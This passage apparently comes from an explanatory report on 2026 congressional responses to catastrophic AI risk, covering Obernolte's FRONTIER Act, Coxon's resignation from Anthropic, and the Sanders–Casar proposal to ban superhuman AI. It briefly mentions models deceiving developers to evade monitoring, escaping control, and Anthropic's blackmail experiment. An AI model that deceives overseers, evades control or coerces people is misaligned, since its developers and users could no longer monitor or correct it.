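That same month, Obernolte had a bill ready, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), that treated such events as a matter for federal law. Its text, dated July 22, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model "evading control" of its developer or user. The bill's list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control and a model deceiving its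 developer to get around monitoring. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke that behaviour, so Anthropic's blackmail experiment would be exempt.

In 2023, Obernolte joked about evil robots and objected to writing rules against unspecified harms. His bill does specify a harm, and it would have independent organisations, licensed by the government, assess how the largest developers control their risks. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is workable for an accident that might kill 60 people but much harder to apply to extinction, because experts disagree widely about its probability and no benefit is obviously large enough to justify it.

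Members spoke more bluntly in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who was still leading alignment research at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* collected the responses from Congress. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said the companies were in "a blind race to build a death machine first". Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch. Cruz, who had criticised the Biden administration in 2025 for treating AI as dangerous, now called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

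Axios wrote that the break-in at Hugging Face had already rattled Washington, but members made these remarks in response to the resignation, so the remarks do not show how much the break-in itself had changed anyone's mind. Members also made them outside hearings, so nobody could ask Murphy or Cruz what he would do about the danger.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, proposed the most far-reaching measure, a ban on AI that could surpass human cognition. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the two had introduced it the week before Coxon resigned, but also quoted Sanders saying he would introduce such a bill soon. He also wanted to pause AI development, an idea that senators of both parties had dismissed as unworkable in 2023. Bourgon had asked for a similar ban at the doomsday forum that year, but only until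 scientists agreed that smarter-than-human AI was safe.

Sanders also invited senators to a briefing the following week on what he called AI's "extraordinary dangers", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Casar wanted Congress to hold hearings. JB Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Common Dreams that all federal protections at the time were voluntary and that no agency could investigate a serious AI incident.

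Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had been waiting for almost a year in the Senate committee responsible for technology. Paul Williams, who runs the Center for Public Enterprise, looked at the committee's schedule and found no AI hearings planned for the next four months. He wrote that the committee's top priority was a bill about college sports.
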